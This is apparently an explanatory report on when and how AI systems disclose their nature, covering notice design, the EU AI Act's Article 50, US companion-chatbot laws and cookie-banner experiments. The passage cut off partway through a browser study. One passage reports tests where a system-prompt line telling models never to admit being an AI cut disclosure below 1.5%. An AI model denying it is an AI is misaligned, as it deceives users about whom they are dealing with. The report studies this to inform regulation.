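# When and how an AI system should tell users what it is and what it does

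## What an AI disclosure is and the choices in designing one

An AI disclosure is any message that tells a person an AI system is involved, or what that system does. Examples include the label "AI assistant" above a chat window, a recorded sentence at the start of a phone call, and a chatbot's truthful answer to the question "Are you human?" An identity disclosure covers only whether the other party is a machine, while a purpose disclosure covers what the operator has set the system up to achieve, and for whom. Some jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, now require disclosures of some kind. Displaying a required notice does not guarantee that people take it in, which may depend on when it appears, how long it stays or how often it returns, and what form it has.

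A patient who phones a clinic for an appointment may hear a fluent, human-sounding voice that belongs to an AI. Suppliers already sell such systems. Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* describes one for British family doctors that answers the call, asks triage questions (which sort patients by urgency) and enters the answers in the practice's workflow for staff to review.

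This caller may need to know that the voice is a machine, since people may speak differently to a machine, confide different things to it, or ask for somebody else. The caller may also want to know whom the system acts for, which could be the practice alone or also the company that supplies the software. It also helps to know what the system will do with the call, particularly whether a member of staff will read the answers before anybody acts on them, and where the system is unreliable.

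That last item can matter most. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor Because AI "Receptionists" Can't Understanding* (Landymore, 2026) describes "Emma", an AI receptionist at several clinics in South Yorkshire. The local health watchdog said that Emma could not always follow a broad Yorkshire accent, and one patient hung up without booking an appointment. Announcing that Emma is a machine would have done little for that patient, but a warning about accents and a quick route to a human receptionist might have helped more. Emma can take many calls at once, which cuts the wait, so the clinics have a reason to keep callers with it. That could affect how prominently they advertise the option of reaching a human.

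### Timing, channel, modality and control

Designers of privacy notices worked on similar problems a decade earlier. In *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015) observed that people ignore most privacy notices because the notices are neither usable nor useful. They surveyed the research and drew up a design space, or map of a designer's options, with four dimensions: timing, channel, modality and control. Schaub's slides *User-centric privacy* (2019) list all the options, and a glossary from the Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC) in Brazil defines each in a line.

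Designers can time a notice in six ways. It can appear at setup, when somebody first uses the system, or just in time, when the system collects or uses information. It can depend on context, such as a change of location. It can be periodic, repeating at a fixed interval, or persistent, like the status-bar icon that shows a phone is sharing its location. It can also be on demand, appearing only when a user looks for it.

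Channel is the route by which the notice reaches the user. The primary channel is the device or platform the person is already using, a secondary channel is a different one, and a public channel is, for example, a sign about video surveillance. Modality is the sense or form the notice uses, which can be visual, auditory, haptic (such as a vibration) or machine-readable, meaning data that other software can turn into a notice. Control is how the notice is linked to a choice. A blocking notice forces the user to choose before continuing, a non-blocking notice offers control without requiring a response, and a decoupled notice is separate from the system, on a website or in a manual.

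| Dimension | How each option could look on the clinic call | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At setup: a leaflet at registration. Just in time: a sentence before the triage questions. Context-dependent: a warning after the system mishears twice. Periodic: a reminder every few minutes. Persistent: a faint tone throughout. On demand: a true answer to "Are you a person?" | Every spoken notice uses up the caller's time |
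| Channel | Primary: the call itself. Secondary: a text message. Public: a poster in the waiting room | A text needs a mobile number; a poster misses people who only phone |
| Modality | Auditory: speech or a tone. Visual: the text or poster. Haptic: a buzz from the handset. Machine-readable: a signal that the caller's phone converts into a label | A caller with the phone at their ear sees no screen |
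| Control | Blocking: the caller must say "continue" or "reception". Non-blocking: the greeting mentions reception and the call proceeds. Decoupled: a page on the clinic's website | Blocking delays urgent callers |

Some of these options depend on earlier arrangements. Notices by text or email, as Campus Technology's *Research* (2016) explains, require the user to have agreed to them and given contact details during setup. For a clinic, "setup" is ambiguous. The patient may have registered years before the practice installed the AI, so a notice at registration is quite different from one in the greeting of a first call, although both could be described as notices at the start.

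The map does not rank its options, but *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices* (Spice, 2016) reports an example in which Schaub compares two times for giving notice. When a phone app wants the user's contact list, a notice at the moment of access should work better than one at installation. Experiments are needed to test whether the same holds for a conversation with an AI. An app opens the contact list at one identifiable moment, whereas the AI on the phone is involved from its first word. The triage questions are closer to Schaub's case, because the clinic can say what will happen to the answers just before the caller gives them.

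Schaub and colleagues also treat persistence as part of timing, but it is better to keep the two separate. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), a study with 20 participants, sorted the timings people wanted into one-time, repeated and persistent. Its one-time group includes both a notice at sign-up and a just-in-time notice, which a user might see weeks apart. When a notice appears and how often it appears can therefore vary independently, and researchers who change both at once in an experiment cannot tell which one mattered.

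### Interface, content and the model's own words

The sentence "You are speaking with an automated system" can reach the caller by more than one route, and the route determines who can remove it. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes three routes: the interface around the model, marks embedded in the content, and the model's own output.

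Some disclosures are part of the interface, such as a chat label or a recording that plays before the AI comes on the line. The deployer, meaning the business that uses the system under its own authority, decides whether to include them. Interface notices are technically easy to add, and they reach people who would never think to ask. But a fraudster will omit them, and an honest deployer with a website, an app and three phone lines may forget one. Users can also miss a notice that is there. In January 2026, Gausen and colleagues took screenshots of the notices on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and on the companion platform Character.AI. They remark on the small type and suggest that it may be a deliberate way to keep the experience immersive while technically meeting transparency requirements.

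Marks in the content include watermarks, which are patterns in audio or text that software can detect, and signed records of origin that travel with a file. The developer of the model has to insert the mark, and the platform that carries the content has to check for it and display the result. If the platform doesn't, users must know that a checking tool exists and how to read its output. Compressing the content or converting it to another format can destroy a watermark by accident, and people can also remove one deliberately. Of the three places for a disclosure, this one currently helps the patient on the phone least, because nobody can hear the mark and Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as an open problem.

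Disclosure can also come from the model's own output. The developer influences this through training, and the deployer through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to identify themselves whenever a user directly asks, because they argue that a deployer cannot unilaterally remove behaviour that is part of the model. This is a sensible goal, but the models they tested did not meet it. A single line in the system prompt telling the model never to admit being an AI cut disclosure to below 1.5% in every text system.

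A recording and a model-generated sentence may sound the same to the caller, but the difference matters a lot to a regulator. The deployer is responsible for the recording, but whether the model answers truthfully depends partly on its developer, which has no contact with the clinic's patients.

### What it means for a disclosure to register

A disclosure works when the person notices it, understands it and can use it in a decision. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose an AI system answers a clinic's phone and introduces itself as a "virtual receptionist." One patient misses the greeting because he is looking for a pen. Another hears it but pictures a woman working from home. A third understands that she is talking to an AI but can't use that knowledge because she has no other way to get an appointment.

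Users ignore many privacy notices and security warnings. *Bolder is Better*, a paper on the design of privacy notices, describes an earlier experiment with a fictitious social network in which only 26% of participants read the privacy policy. The average reading time was one minute and 14 seconds, though the 7,977-word text should take a college-educated reader more than 28 minutes. The 2023 review *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* cites field and laboratory studies in which users routinely ignored security warnings. Lack of time is a fairer explanation than carelessness. Schaub's slides cite an estimate that reading the policies of every website one visits would take 244 hours a year.

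A study can find improvement on one measure and none on another because the two measure different things. In a social media experiment in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2021), participants reported feeling more in control, but they did not complete the tasks more accurately or understand the consequences better. If the researchers had asked only how people felt, the result would have looked like a success. Asking callers whether they found a disclosure "clear" can mislead in the same way.

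How much a disclosure tells people also depends on what they already believe. Schaub's slides cite a study of privacy notices in which 94% of people expected their steps to be collected but only 31% expected their location to be. A notice about steps would have told almost nobody anything new. Similarly, "this is an AI" adds little on the website of a well-known chatbot but a good deal on a clinic's telephone line.

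Use is probably the hardest step to observe. Whether a caller stays on the line after learning that the voice is an AI doesn't prove much by itself. A caller who stays may have weighed the fact and decided not to mind, or may have ignored it. A caller who hangs up has reacted, but perhaps out of plain dislike of machines. A better test would give people a decision in which the disclosed fact matters, such as whether to double-check the name of a medicine that the system has just repeated back, and then compare those who received the disclosure with those who did not.

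### Which studies can measure what

In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary the notice people encounter in everyday life and record what they do. Nobody is paying attention for the researchers' benefit, so this is the best evidence on whether a notice changes ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence on whether people understand the notice, because a log of clicks or hang-ups doesn't record what they believed.

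In laboratory experiments, which now often take place online, participants complete a set task and then answer questions. Habib, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Okay, whatever*, had 1,109 people shop on a mock website, showed each one of 12 versions of a cookie banner, and surveyed them afterwards. This control lets researchers isolate a single design feature and test comprehension directly, but the set-up can also draw attention to a notice that participants would otherwise have missed. *Bolder is Better* mentions two experiments that favoured shorter privacy notices, both of which explicitly told people to read. Those results help show how well people understood the notices, but not whether they would have looked at them without being told to.

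In an audit, researchers inspect notices already in use, so they need no participants. For example, *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion* found that over 80% of the privacy policies examined left out important details about a choice, such as whether opting out of targeted advertising would stop all tracking. Some policies linked to opt-out pages that offered no way to opt out. Such an audit can establish that a notice could not have informed its readers properly, but not that a complete notice would have.

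Model tests also don't involve human users. Researchers ask an AI system the same question many times under different instructions and count the answers. Gausen and colleagues combined 20 wordings of the identity question with 35 system prompts and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases for a text model. A second AI model sorted the answers, and human annotators checked a sample. These tests measure how often a system discloses, but not whether a listener would notice or believe the disclosure.

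Prototype studies test designs that no company yet offers. Researchers build a working version, or sometimes only a sketch, and let a fairly small group try it or comment on it. This helps them learn whether a design is feasible and what people object to, but it is a poor way to estimate how large an effect would be across a population. People may also request things they would then ignore. For example, all 20 participants in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* proposed at least one fixed, non-interactive element, a category that includes the ordinary written notices many people skip.

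### Notice, choice and consent

Much of the strongest evidence on notices concerns cookie banners. The main difficulty in applying it to AI disclosures is that cookie banners present users with a choice, while AI disclosures usually only inform them.

Feng, Yao and Sadeh (2021), in *A Design Space for Privacy Choices*, built a second design space around this distinction. They thought the single "control" dimension in the work of Schaub and colleagues was too limited, because a company could attach a token option to its notice and consider its product privacy-friendly. Their version keeps timing, channel and modality and adds two dimensions, type and functionality. Type covers the kinds of choice on offer, including yes-or-no choices, menus, choices that vary with time and place, and legal requests such as erasure. Functionality covers what the system must do to present the options, enforce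 the decision and confirm it to the user. In their slides in *Designing Meaningful Privacy*, Feng and Yao (2021) also add personalised timing and drop persistent timing, which makes some sense, because a question eventually needs an answer and can't just stay on view like a notice.

On this account, consent is one narrow type of choice, in which the user either agrees or does not get the service. Feng and colleagues note that many users get used to ignoring such agreements and consent anyway. A patient who hears that the receptionist is an AI and stays on the line has received a notice, but has hardly consented if they need a doctor and the clinic has no other number.

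Feng and colleagues describe three relations between notice and choice, and each has a counterpart on the clinic call. The two are decoupled if the greeting only announces an AI. They are integrated if the greeting continues, "say 'reception' to speak to a member of staff". Software acting for the user can also mediate between them, as a phone might if it recognised an AI caller and applied its owner's standing preference. The integrated form is the closest to a cookie banner, so lessons from banners should carry over to it most easily. Research cited by Feng and colleagues gives a separate reason to prefer the integrated form. People felt a greater violation of their privacy when they learned of a practice and could do nothing about it. If AI disclosure works the same way, a bare announcement could annoy callers without helping them.

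Findings about cookie banners transfer less reliably to disclosures that only inform. Researchers can compare banner designs by their acceptance rates, but a spoken "I'm an AI assistant" produces no click, so they have to ask callers what they believed or infer it from what callers did next. Operators' motives also differ. A website that wants consent has a motive to steer the user's answer, whereas a business that must disclose an AI, and would prefer that customers not dwell on it, has a motive to make the notice easy to miss. Findings about attention seem more likely to apply to these disclosures than findings about which button people press. One that plausibly applies is habituation, the decline in people's response to a repeated stimulus.

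A human-sounding voice keeps giving the impression of a person even after the greeting discloses that it is an AI, whereas nothing on a web page contradicts a banner after the visitor dismisses it. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which synthetic speech evoked a stronger sense of personhood than text did, even among users who knew that the system was artificial. A caller could therefore understand the greeting but be treating the voice as a person again five minutes later.

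## What the law requires on timing, repetition and format

The effect of a greeting may wear off during a call, so legislators have to decide whether one notice is enough. In the European Union, one prominent notice is usually enough. New York requires operators of companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user, to repeat the notice at least every three hours. Both rules are based on guesses about what people notice and remember, which experiments can test.

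### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This requirement does not apply where that is obvious, or to some law-enforcement systems. Under Article 50(5), people must get this information no later than the first interaction, in a "clear and distinguishable manner", and it must meet the accessibility rules that apply to the product. Neither paragraph specifies the wording or size of the notice, or how often to repeat it.

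The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give more detail. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce Article 50 as well as for companies, so a provider who departs from them takes a risk.

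The duty falls on the provider, not the deployer. If a clinic in Dublin rented an AI receptionist, the provider would have to build in the notice and make sure callers still received it once the clinic was using the system. This may be difficult, because the clinic could replace the greeting or write a system prompt that undermines the notice.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies only to direct, two-way exchanges. A receptionist who uses an AI tool to help word her answers doesn't have to mention it. But the duty still applies if the AI writes the replies and no member of staff properly reviews and sends them, even if staff could step in.

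### What counts as a clear notice

The European Commission treats a notice as clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and as distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. A notice that people can easily miss in normal use does not meet this standard. The standard doesn't cover whether people can use the information, and Article 50 doesn't oblige a provider to show that real users understood the notice.

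Some common practices are not enough on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions or a watermark that only software can read. The notice "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and "this system uses LLMs" mentions a technology without explaining what it means for the user. The word "assistant" alone is ambiguous, so a clinic's "virtual receptionist" label would probably be insufficient too.

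For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement, particularly for visually impaired people, but isn't enough by itself. For text, the Commission suggests a plain-language label near the text box and a greeting that mentions AI, with a badge that stays in view where the risks justify it. It also recommends standard icons, which it says are easier to recognise and process.

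Providers must consider everyone likely to use the system. If it is open to the general public, that includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Notices for children should be short and easy to find, and should reach them gradually so that they remember more.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, have to disclose more. An agent that phones a restaurant must say that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The second disclosure goes beyond identity and partly explains the agent's purpose. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person who gave it the task at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

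EU consumer law can require the notice earlier. If someone buys a subscription to an AI companion, the AI may be a main characteristic of the service. The trader would then have to disclose it before the customer commits to the contract, even if it is obvious.

### When the Commission expects more than one notice

The European Commission considers a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction with a system "likely to suffice in most instances". Riskier settings are likely to need periodic reminders and context-aware disclosures. These settings include systems that deal with children or elderly people, conversations with users in distress, AI companions, and advice on health, money or law. A clinic's phone line is probably one of them, since many callers are elderly and triage is close to health advice.

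For long calls, the Commission recommends reminders particularly after an interruption or when the system changes its role. On the clinic call, the receptionist's move from booking an appointment to asking about symptoms could count as a change of role. The guidelines don't set an interval for reminders.

They are also unclear about returning users. One paragraph refers to a notice before the system's first interaction with a particular person, while another calls for a notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. Someone who opens the same chatbot every morning might need only one notice ever under the first paragraph, but one every day under the second.

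The wording is firmer about disclosure in response to the user. Providers "must" ensure that the system discloses what it is whenever a user asks, and whenever the exchange suggests that the user is probably confused about it. The second duty is a form of adaptive disclosure, and a system that recognises confusion is much harder to build than one that discloses on a timer. For example, a caller who asks "Have you worked there long?" clearly thinks the voice belongs to a person, but hasn't asked whether it is a machine.

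The Commission also warns against too much disclosure. Notices should be proportionate, so that they do not disrupt users or cause habituation ("banner blindness"), a familiar complaint about the EU's cookie rules. Providers of AI companions therefore have to give reminders often enough to keep users aware, but not so often that users stop reading them, and there is no set frequency to follow.

### The exception for obvious AI

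A provider can skip the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission takes this standard from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target audience, and then asks whether an average member of that group would realise they are dealing with an AI. Details such as a human-sounding voice or a photograph of a person beside the chat window make this less obvious.

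The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Most people know that chatbots exist, but they may not recognise one when they meet it. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an in-house tool for trained staff, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game if every player would realise what it is. It doesn't cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, or a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's.

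If vulnerable members of the public can use a system and its nature is less obvious to them, the provider can't rely on the exception. In practice, most consumer chatbots will need a notice, even famous ones that nearly all their users know are AI. This protects the few who would otherwise be fooled, but everyone else sees a notice they don't need, which is one way people learn to ignore notices.

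### Companion chatbots in New York and California

In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force.

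New York's notice rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice at the beginning of any interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The notice must state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age.

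New York's AI companion law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions unprompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). A system must do all three to be covered, and systems used solely for customer service are excluded.

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to also cover some general-purpose chatbots, because the test is what a system can do. The law exempts customer-service bots, stand-alone voice assistants that don't form relationships, and some video-game characters.

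For adults, California's Senate Bill 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It doesn't specify when the notice must appear or require the operator to repeat it. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI. At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, it must also remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. New York requires a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, but not a suggestion to take a break.

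### New rules for children

California is replacing that reminder. Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, deletes the provisions of Senate Bill 243 that apply only to minors (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must tell them they are dealing with an AI, in language and a format suited to a child. The notice must be "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", but the law doesn't define "periodically".

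It does limit a child, by default, to one hour per session and two hours a day on an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings. A child on the default settings would therefore never have reached the old three-hour reminder.

The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The new notice and the time limits become compulsory six months later. Between those dates, California law seems to require no periodic reminder for minors.

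Adam's Law comes closer than the other rules to requiring that users notice and understand a disclosure. Disclosures to children must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By the start of 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interfaces on representative samples of children and parents to make sure that both groups can find and use the safety features. The law also bans dark patterns in those features. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give all of them the children's protections, so some adults may receive the periodic notices.

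New York has also added a law for minors. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bars 12 categories of unsafe chatbot feature, including pretending to be human. The three-hour notice remains in place.

### Washington and the other laws starting in 2027

Washington's law, House Bill 2225, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like New York's, it requires a notice for all users at the beginning and at least every three hours. The interval is shorter if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors; Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* gives it as one hour. The law does not specify what the notice must contain or where it must appear, as Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out.

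The rule on what the chatbot itself says is more unusual. The bill from the Washington State Legislature requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when asked, and from producing any output that conflicts with the notice. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states have such a rule only for minors. An operator whose system prompt told the chatbot never to admit being an AI, as in the tests by Gausen and colleagues, would have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable.

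Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 has stricter rules where the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the chatbot must then disclose that its output is artificial and must not claim to be sentient or human. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind the user to take a break.

Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island also take effect in 2027. All 12 states require a clear and conspicuous disclosure, but Tobey and colleagues found that some require it only at the outset, while others require repeated or persistent notices. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, covering any bot that simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship.

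Colorado's law requires providers to estimate users' ages so they know when to apply the rules for minors. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Eichen and Leong expect Colorado's rules to accept largely the same methods as California's draft regulations, which allow facial analysis and government identification but reject a user's own statement of age.

### How the hours are counted

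The notice provisions in New York and California use the phrase "every three hours" but don't explain when one interaction ends and the next begins. An adult might open a companion chatbot six times in a day and talk for 50 minutes each time, five hours in all. If each conversation counts separately, New York requires one notice that day, because the opening notice need not appear more than once a day and no conversation reaches three hours.

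Washington has no daily cap, so the same day could require six notices. That number is open to argument because an earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, listed the start of a new session as a separate occasion for a notice, and the later text omits it. An operator might infer from the omission that a user who returns after lunch isn't starting a new interaction. In California, an adult who could tell that the chatbot was an AI might see no notice at all.

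If an adult talked for five hours without a pause, New York and Washington would both require two notices, one at the start and one after three hours. In Washington, a user known to be a minor would get at least five.

### Customer service in California

The companion laws mostly exempt customer service, but California has now passed a separate law for it. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect at the start of 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must not present a customer-service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, in the same medium the chatbot uses. A voice system therefore needs a spoken notice, and a line on the company's website isn't enough.

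Assembly Bill 1609 also requires businesses to let customers ask for a human agent during business hours, through ordinary commands or a spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Businesses might therefore give the AI notice and offer a human agent in the same greeting, although the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't set a deadline for the notice or require businesses to repeat it.

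The patient calling about an appointment would probably get none of these disclosures. A small clinic falls below the revenue threshold, and the law exempts hospitals' communications about care, expressly including appointment scheduling and intake.

| Rule | First notice | Repetition | Form | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 (since August 2026) | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | No fixed interval. Under the guidelines, reminders in riskier settings, and disclosure when the user asks or seems confused | Clear, distinguishable and accessible, by any suitable technique | Child-friendly notices; reminders likely to be necessary |
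| New York, companions (since November 2025) | At the start, no more than once a day | At least every three hours | Spoken or written | Same notice; from January 2027, no pretending to be human |
| California, SB 243 (since January 2026) | If a reasonable person would be misled; no set time | None for adults | Clear and conspicuous | Known minors: AI disclosure, and a reminder with a suggested break every three hours, until Adam's Law deletes both |
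| California, Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | A notice to children; no set time | "Periodically" in extended interactions | Language and format suited to a child | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day; no claiming to be human |
| Washington, companions (from January 2027) | At the start | At least every three hours | Clear and conspicuous | At least every hour |
| California, AB 1609, customer service (from 2027) | If a reasonable person is likely to be misled; no set time | None | In the medium the chatbot uses | No special rule |

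### Penalties and enforcement

EU fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, but the European Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

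American penalties are smaller per breach but can accumulate. Under New York's companion law, the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state's new law for minors carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 and sets up a public website for complaints. Levy (2026) adds in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that an operator could have to shut the chatbot down and destroy data.

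In California, anyone injured by an operator's violation of Senate Bill 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Under Assembly Bill 1609, the maximum is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring those cases, and the sums are small for a business with revenue above $500 million. Washington lets users sue.

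### What lawmakers expect the notices to do

The European Commission mainly wants notices to inform people. Its guidelines also mention impersonation, fraud and manipulation, but the stated purpose of Article 50(1) is to let people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. A study could test whether a notice achieves this by checking whether people who saw it were better at spotting the system's mistakes.

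The reminder has a different purpose in New York, where state legislator Alex Bores told the public broadcaster WSKG (2025) that it interrupts the process of developing feelings for an AI. The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* says that vulnerable people of all ages turn to these chatbots for someone to talk to, which helps explain why the rule isn't limited to children.

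Repeating a notice does little to inform users who already know what it says, but it may still interrupt them. If interruption is the purpose, researchers should measure whether reminders lead users to take breaks or become less attached. The three-hour interval seems poorly suited to Bores's aim, because someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening could become deeply attached without ever seeing a mid-conversation reminder.

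Adam's Law also limits long conversations by ending the session after an hour unless a parent has changed the setting. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026) describes the aim as addressing "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions by children".

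## Field experiments on cookie banners

Europe has already tried mandatory notices on a very large scale. A 2009 directive required websites to ask before storing inessential data on a visitor's device, mostly in small files called cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and requires a clear and informed act of consent. By the middle of that year, about 62% of popular European websites displayed a cookie banner. Websites can log how visitors respond to a banner, so researchers can vary its design at random and observe what thousands of ordinary visitors do.

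### Position, choices and wording on a German shopping site

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports three such experiments, run between November 2018 and March 2019 with 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping site. Most visitors came from a search engine, looked at one page of product information or reviews, and left. More than three-quarters used a phone or tablet. Each visitor saw only one version of the banner, even on later pages and visits. Visitors didn't know about the experiment until they clicked the banner or 30 seconds had passed, when a survey invitation replaced the banner.

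The first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, tested six positions for a banner with equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons. A banner in the bottom-left corner got a click from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The corner banners were boxes, so their shape may explain part of the difference. Still, bars were the usual design at the time. In a sample of 1,000 real banners, Utz and colleagues found 58% at the bottom and 27% at the top.

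The researchers' explanation is that the corner box covered the text people had come to read, while the top bar mostly covered a logo or a header. The results for different screens fit this account. Among desktop visitors, 5.5% of those with large, high-resolution screens responded, compared with 25.6% of those with smaller screens, where a banner hides more of the page. On a phone, the bottom of the screen is also easier to reach with a thumb.

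The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, kept the banner at the bottom left and varied the choices on it. Some versions nudged visitors towards acceptance by highlighting the "Accept" button or ticking the checkboxes in advance.

| Banner | Plain version | Version with a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| No option: a statement with an "X" to close it | Nothing to accept | Not tested |
| Confirmation: "Accept" only | 39.2% accepted on mobile devices, 21.1% on desktop | 50.8% on mobile devices, 26.9% on desktop |
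| Binary: "Accept" and "Decline" | More visitors accepted than declined | More visitors accepted than declined |
| Categories: a checkbox for each purpose, such as marketing | Under 0.1% accepted everything | About 30% accepted everything on mobile devices, 10% on desktop |
| Vendors: a checkbox for each outside company, such as Facebook | Under 0.1% accepted everything | About 30% accepted everything on mobile devices, 10% on desktop |

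Binary banners on mobile devices had the highest response rate, at 55%. The vendor banners took up the most space but had the highest average share of visitors who did nothing, so size alone doesn't guarantee a response. When the checkboxes started empty, 1% to 4% of visitors ticked at least one.

Visitors responded more often in this experiment than in the first, especially on phones. Between the two experiments, Utz and colleagues had fixed a fault that made the text tiny on some phones, and the fix also made the banners larger. They think this explains the increase, although they did not test size separately.

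The third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, used the category banner with empty checkboxes. Two of its four versions used the phrase "uses cookies" to describe the site, and two used "collects your data". Each wording appeared with and without a link to the privacy policy. The word "cookies" led slightly more people to make a choice, and more of them refused. The link did not significantly change how many people responded. In every version, at most 0.1% accepted everything and between 0.3% and 1.4% allowed at least one category.

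Utz and colleagues measured the size of these effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.31 for position, 0.50 for choices and nudging, and 0.08 for wording. Wording can still matter for an AI notice, because a clearer sentence could help many more people understand the notice without changing how many click on it.

### Consent requests that look like licence agreements

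An earlier experiment found that wording can matter because of what it reminds people of. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who might be expected to take such requests seriously. They varied three features of the dialog to produce 12 versions. Some asked politely or had button text suggesting that the decision was voluntary.

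In this experiment, politeness and voluntary-sounding buttons made consent less likely, although social psychologists had found that polite requests make people more likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell believe politeness had a small positive effect, but that it was outweighed by users' habit of blindly accepting anything that resembled a licence agreement. In their view, users formed this habit because they had to accept so many licence agreements before they could use programs, and a polite request interrupted it by looking less like one.

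The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help. These are indirect signs of thought, since a slow answer can also come from someone who has stepped away from the screen, but most studies of banners lack even these measures.

Later researchers have mostly found that wording has little effect on consent. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, reports that many changes to the text, including button labels, had no significant effect. An exception was whether a button's label presented the choice as a gain or a loss.

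### A week of banners in American browsers

While the German experiments covered one website, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) followed 563 American adults across thousands of sites. Participants installed a browser extension that showed the researchers' own banner, replacing the site's banner if there was one. Where it could, the extension passed each choice on to the website, so the choices had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

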